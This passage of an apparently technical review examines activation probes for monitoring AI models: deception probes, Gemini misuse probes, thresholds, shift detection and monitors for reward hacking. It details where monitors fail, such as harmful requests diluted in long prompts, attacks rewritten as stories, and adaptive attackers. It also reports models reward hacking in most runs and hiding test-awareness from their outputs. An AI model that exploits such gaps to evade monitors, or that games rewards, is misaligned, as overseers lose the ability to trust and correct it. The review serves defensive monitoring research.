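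Kumar also reports that a single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and rejects the idea that deception has a single direction. But a linear probe also scores activations along a single direction, so this result can't mean that no direction separates honest from deceptive text within a dataset. Probes also failed to transfer between different domains of deception. Kumar attributes this to the geometry of the representations, so training on more styles may not fix it.

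### Choosing a repair

The repairs ask for different kinds of data, which often decides what an operator can do.

| Failure | Evidence for it | Repair | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | The ranking is still good, but the false-alarm rate is wrong | Recalibration | Harmless inputs from actual use |
| Wrongly learned concept | The probe follows form or style when the concept changes | Better-contrasted data, or a subspace without the misleading cues | Examples that separate the concept from the cue, or a good guess about which directions generalise |
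| Rotated direction | Separate probes work, but one trained on all contexts does not | Local probes, or another place to read the model | Labelled examples from each context |

Recalibration takes the least effort, but it cannot change the order in which a probe ranks inputs. Local probes can, and some evidence supports using them to detect deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the instruction used in training explained 70 percent of a probe's performance, and that aiming probes at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved accuracy by an average of 20 percent across ten scenarios. The closely related *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) advises organisations to build specialised probes for the threats they face rather than look for a universal detector.

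However, local probes are a poor remedy when a probe has learned the wrong concept. If every harmful prompt in a dataset has the same form, a probe fitted to that dataset will learn the form, and fitting separate probes to smaller groups of the data creates more opportunities for such shortcuts. Each local probe could then score almost perfectly in its own context without detecting harm.

They also produce more false alarms when run together. If an operator doesn't know which kind of deception to expect and runs ten probes, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, up to 10 percent of harmless inputs will trigger at least one. Keeping the total at 1 percent could require a limit of 0.1 percent for each probe, and the results at strict thresholds suggest that the probes would then miss many cases they would otherwise catch.

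## Misuse probes built for Gemini, and monitoring after deployment

Google runs activation probes on live traffic to its Gemini models to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes monitor only what users send, not the model's responses. Attackers are hard to distinguish from security engineers because both may ask, for example, how a past breach worked or whether some code has a vulnerability.

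Checking every prompt with a second language model as capable as the first might double the cost of the service. A probe adds only a small calculation per token because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

### From token scores to a prompt score

A prompt has one activation per token, so a probe produces thousands of scores that the monitor must combine into one. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0, ordinary tokens score −1, and each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 4. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5 and the alarm goes off. At 250 tokens the average is 0, and at 1,000 it is −0.75, so the alarm does not go off even though the prompt contains the same request.

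The harmless long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code from public repositories. The long attacks were built similarly, with a harmful request placed before, after or among the code. At that length, the average in our example is −0.9997, compared with −1 for a harmless prompt. Harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.0003, so no threshold would separate them from the attacks.

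Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm about 1 percent of the time. With 900,000 tokens, a false alarm is practically certain. (Neighbouring tokens have related scores, so the real rate would be lower.)

Several methods lie between these extremes. Attention pooling is a weighted average in which the probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. A moving average gives half the weight to the current token, a quarter to the one before it, and so on. A rolling mean averages ten neighbouring tokens at a time. For both the moving average and the rolling mean, the monitor uses the highest value reached. For the table, we assume that attention pooling gives suspicious tokens 100 times the weight of ordinary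 ones.

| Method | 50-token request in 900,000 tokens | One stray token scoring 6 in 900,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention pooling | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 4 | 6 |
| Highest moving average | 4 | 2.5 |
| Highest rolling mean | 4 | −0.3 |

Attention pooling works well on short prompts. The harmful request would get 84 percent of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but it gets about half a percent in one of 900,000 tokens. Only the rolling mean gives the right result in both columns, because a harmful request lasts for many tokens and a stray high score usually doesn't.

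### Error rates by type of shift

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts. They also used those prompts to choose the threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The linear probes score each activation along one direction. The other probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, and most then use several "heads", each of which scores the tokens differently. The table gives percentages.

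| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6 | 75.4 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention pooling | 0.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
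| Trained with attention pooling, used with maximum | 44.0 | 70.5 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Highest rolling mean, with attention | 1.2 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Design found by automated search | 1.7 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.7 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

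No classifier is best on everything, and whether a probe is as good as a language model depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted relative to false alarms. The rolling-mean probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work had a weighted error of 2.64 percent over all the tests, compared with 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they counted missed attacks only a fifth as heavily, the probe did better, with 0.88 percent against Flash's 1.32 percent. Under this second weighting, however, it missed 70 percent of the attacks rewritten as stories.

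### How much of the failure is pooling?

The first two rows of the table are close to a controlled experiment, because both probes were trained the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores and in the threshold chosen to suit each method. Switching from the average to the highest moving average raised the share of long attacks caught from 1 to 98 percent, and the share of long harmless prompts flagged from 0.5 to 14 percent. The share of attacks caught rose far more, so the change did more than make the probe flag more prompts of every kind.

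Pooling therefore explains nearly all of the missed long attacks. A single direction fitted on short prompts still gave harmful passages high scores when hundreds of thousands of tokens of code surrounded them. If the direction had rotated in long contexts, those passages would have scored low, and no way of combining the scores would have found them. The remaining false alarms can also be explained without a rotation, because a long prompt has many chances to produce a high score.

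Training on long prompts adds little with a suitable pooling method. It reduced the share of long attacks missed to 1.3 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the rolling-mean probe, at about the same false-alarm rate. Both probes are nonlinear, so their results provide less evidence about a single direction.

In multi-turn conversations, however, the moving average raised the share of attacks caught from 37 to 95 percent but also raised the share of harmless conversations flagged from 8 to 75 percent, so most of the gain came from flagging more conversations of both kinds. (Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 60 harmless conversations, too few to detect a modest improvement.) Something other than pooling limits these probes. The reason may be that the attacker's intention becomes clear only over several turns, and the training data included just 41 multi-turn attacks.

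The results on stories are also hard to explain by pooling alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself missed a fifth of the stories, so some of these requests may be difficult to recognise. Fitting separate probes on stories and on conversations would help show whether the concept's direction differs between them, but Kramár and colleagues retrained probes this way only for long prompts.

Their linear probes may also be worse than they need to be. On 12 public datasets with no deliberate distribution shift, the same training code gave a linear probe a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, reached about 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. This flaw weakens any conclusion that linear probes are inadequate, but not the comparison between the two pooling methods, because it affects both equally.

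### Long training, automated search and a second opinion

Training on long prompts multiplied the training cost by 22. The activations for a million tokens are so large that the full dataset doesn't fit in the accelerators' memory, and the training program has to keep swapping data in and out. Anyone trying thousands of designs would face this higher cost for each one.

Kramár and colleagues searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention-pooling probe and tested about 2,500 variants. Early in the run, it rediscovered the idea of taking each head's maximum, and the final design also used each head's minimum. The researchers estimate that the search closed about half of the gap between the original probe and a perfect one.

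Most of the improvement over attention pooling in the table comes from long attacks. The feedback that guided the search included some long prompts, so the final design's success on them does not show how it would handle an unforeseen shift. The new design did worse on known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), missing 11 percent instead of 2 percent. Some of the apparent progress was also luck, because a design could score well from a favourable random starting point.

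Combining a probe with a language model in a cascade gave the best results. The monitor accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high ones, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error was lowest when about 8 percent of prompts went to Flash, but even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone had a lower error. However, the error bars overlap, and the researchers picked the best setting from the test results.

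A second opinion on flagged prompts matters because most of a probe's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. The rolling-mean probe missed 8.6 percent of short attacks and flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. If 100 of every million prompts were attacks, it would catch 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 78 would be real.

But a cascade can correct only the errors that fall in its uncertain range. With simple averaging, a long attack gets almost the same score as a harmless prompt, so the monitor would accept it without sending it to Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

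### Why a good ranking can still give bad alarms

Tehabsim and colleagues' detectors showed that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a strict threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found the same problem in other settings, including monitoring AI agents. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an AI agent reads. The probes used the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions. Each case had up to ten attempts.

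A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. With a threshold meant to limit the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. With a threshold meant for 10 percent, it detected 4 and raised no false alarms. A second probe, which read only the last token, detected 20 of the 38 at its own 10 percent threshold, but its actual false-alarm rate was 18.7 percent.

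That overshoot is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 100 cases used to set the threshold and the 75 used to test it had come from the same population, the probability of so many false alarms would have been only about 0.2 percent. The two sets of cases evidently differed, although both came from the same benchmark.

False alarms also add up over the steps of a task, as they do when several probes run together. If each harmless step triggers an alarm 5 percent of the time and the steps are independent, about 40 percent of harmless ten-step tasks trigger at least one. An operator who reviews whole tasks must therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each task.

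Setting the threshold reliably takes a lot of data. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest score among m harmless tasks. If the true false-alarm rate were above 5 percent, the chance that all m tasks scored at or below the threshold would be less than 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5 percent at m = 59. A 1 percent limit needs 299 tasks. Another of Gao's tests, on agents that use a web application, had only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but no threshold could be shown with 95 percent confidence to meet even a 10 percent limit.

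Small samples also make thresholds stricter than necessary. In a test on high-stakes prompts, a combined monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 but caught only 64 percent of them at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was 0.7 percent, so it would probably have caught more at a true 5 percent. Gao had only 69 harmless examples for setting the threshold, so it had to be set at the highest score among them. More examples would help here, but they wouldn't fix the mismatch in AgentDojo.

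Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can be a mistake. For predicting refusals, Gao trained one probe specifically for the range with few false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent threshold it caught 81 percent of refusals, up from 78, and raised fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5 percent threshold made detection much worse.

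### Noticing that the inputs have changed

Labels rarely arrive soon enough to reveal that a monitor's accuracy has dropped. An operator can still watch the distribution of its scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four text classifiers. The method, which would work equally well on probe scores, is as follows:

1. Store a reference set of scores from normal traffic.
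2. Keep the latest 100 scores.
3. For every possible cutoff, compare the share of scores below it in the two sets, and take the largest difference. If 90 percent of reference scores lie below 0.2 but only 60 percent of recent ones do, the difference is at least 0.3.
4. Raise an alarm if this difference exceeds a limit set on streams without a change.

In 86.8 percent of 800 runs, the method detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. The average delay was about 40 prompts. But the new inputs were mostly harmful and the reference inputs harmless, so Leong mainly showed that the method detects a sudden increase in harmful prompts. On varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless the limit was reset on similar traffic.

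This check could easily miss a rotated direction. If a new kind of attack scores like an ordinary prompt, the distribution of scores hardly changes, even though the monitor misses every attack. Rare attacks are also hard to detect this way, because one attack among the latest 100 prompts can shift the comparison by at most one percentage point. Comparing the activations themselves might reveal new inputs with normal-looking scores, but rare ones would still be hard to notice.

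Leong found it harder to correct the monitor after an alarm than to raise the alarm. Leong tried to reuse the old calibration examples by giving more weight to those that resembled the new inputs. The weights came from a linear classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, this linear classifier separated old from new perfectly, so every old example received the same minimal weight. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on the one type of shift where Leong measured the effect. The operator's other option is to collect and label new examples.

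### What laboratories use now

Activation monitors are also starting to be used on the models' own behaviour. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire found this behaviour in 50 to 96 percent of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks. Its examples range from copying a remembered solution to reasoning about hidden tests, so a narrower definition would presumably give lower rates.

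Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning. The concept direction behind this work is a difference in means computed from simple synthetic code, yet one of its highest-scoring internet passages describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. This suggests that the direction carries over from code to prose about gaming a measure, although we can't tell from the highest-scoring passages which cases it misses.

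False alarms are also less of a problem when the behaviour is this common. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, and a hypothetical probe catches 90 percent of them with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about 95 percent of its alarms will be correct. The same probe would be almost useless on its own for detecting rare cyberattacks, because most of its alarms would be false.

A monitor used during training must also keep working as the model's weights change, and the Olmo results showed that training can rotate the directions for harmful requests. However, *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) reports that, for one coding model, a monitor prepared on an earlier checkpoint still detected reward hacking without any changes after reinforcement learning had made the hacking more common. This monitor summarises how the activations develop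 over a response in a few variables, so its success doesn't establish that a fixed linear direction would have kept working after the same training.

Laboratories want such monitors partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations.

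OpenAI has seen a similar trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models grow more capable. The evidence is indirect, because the study measures how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write, not how often monitors fail. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

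Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, read activations without probes. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a scenario as a test but did not mention this in its output. The method does not require choosing a concept direction in advance. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A language model must also write a text for every activation examined, so screening all of a service's traffic this way would take far more computation than using a probe.
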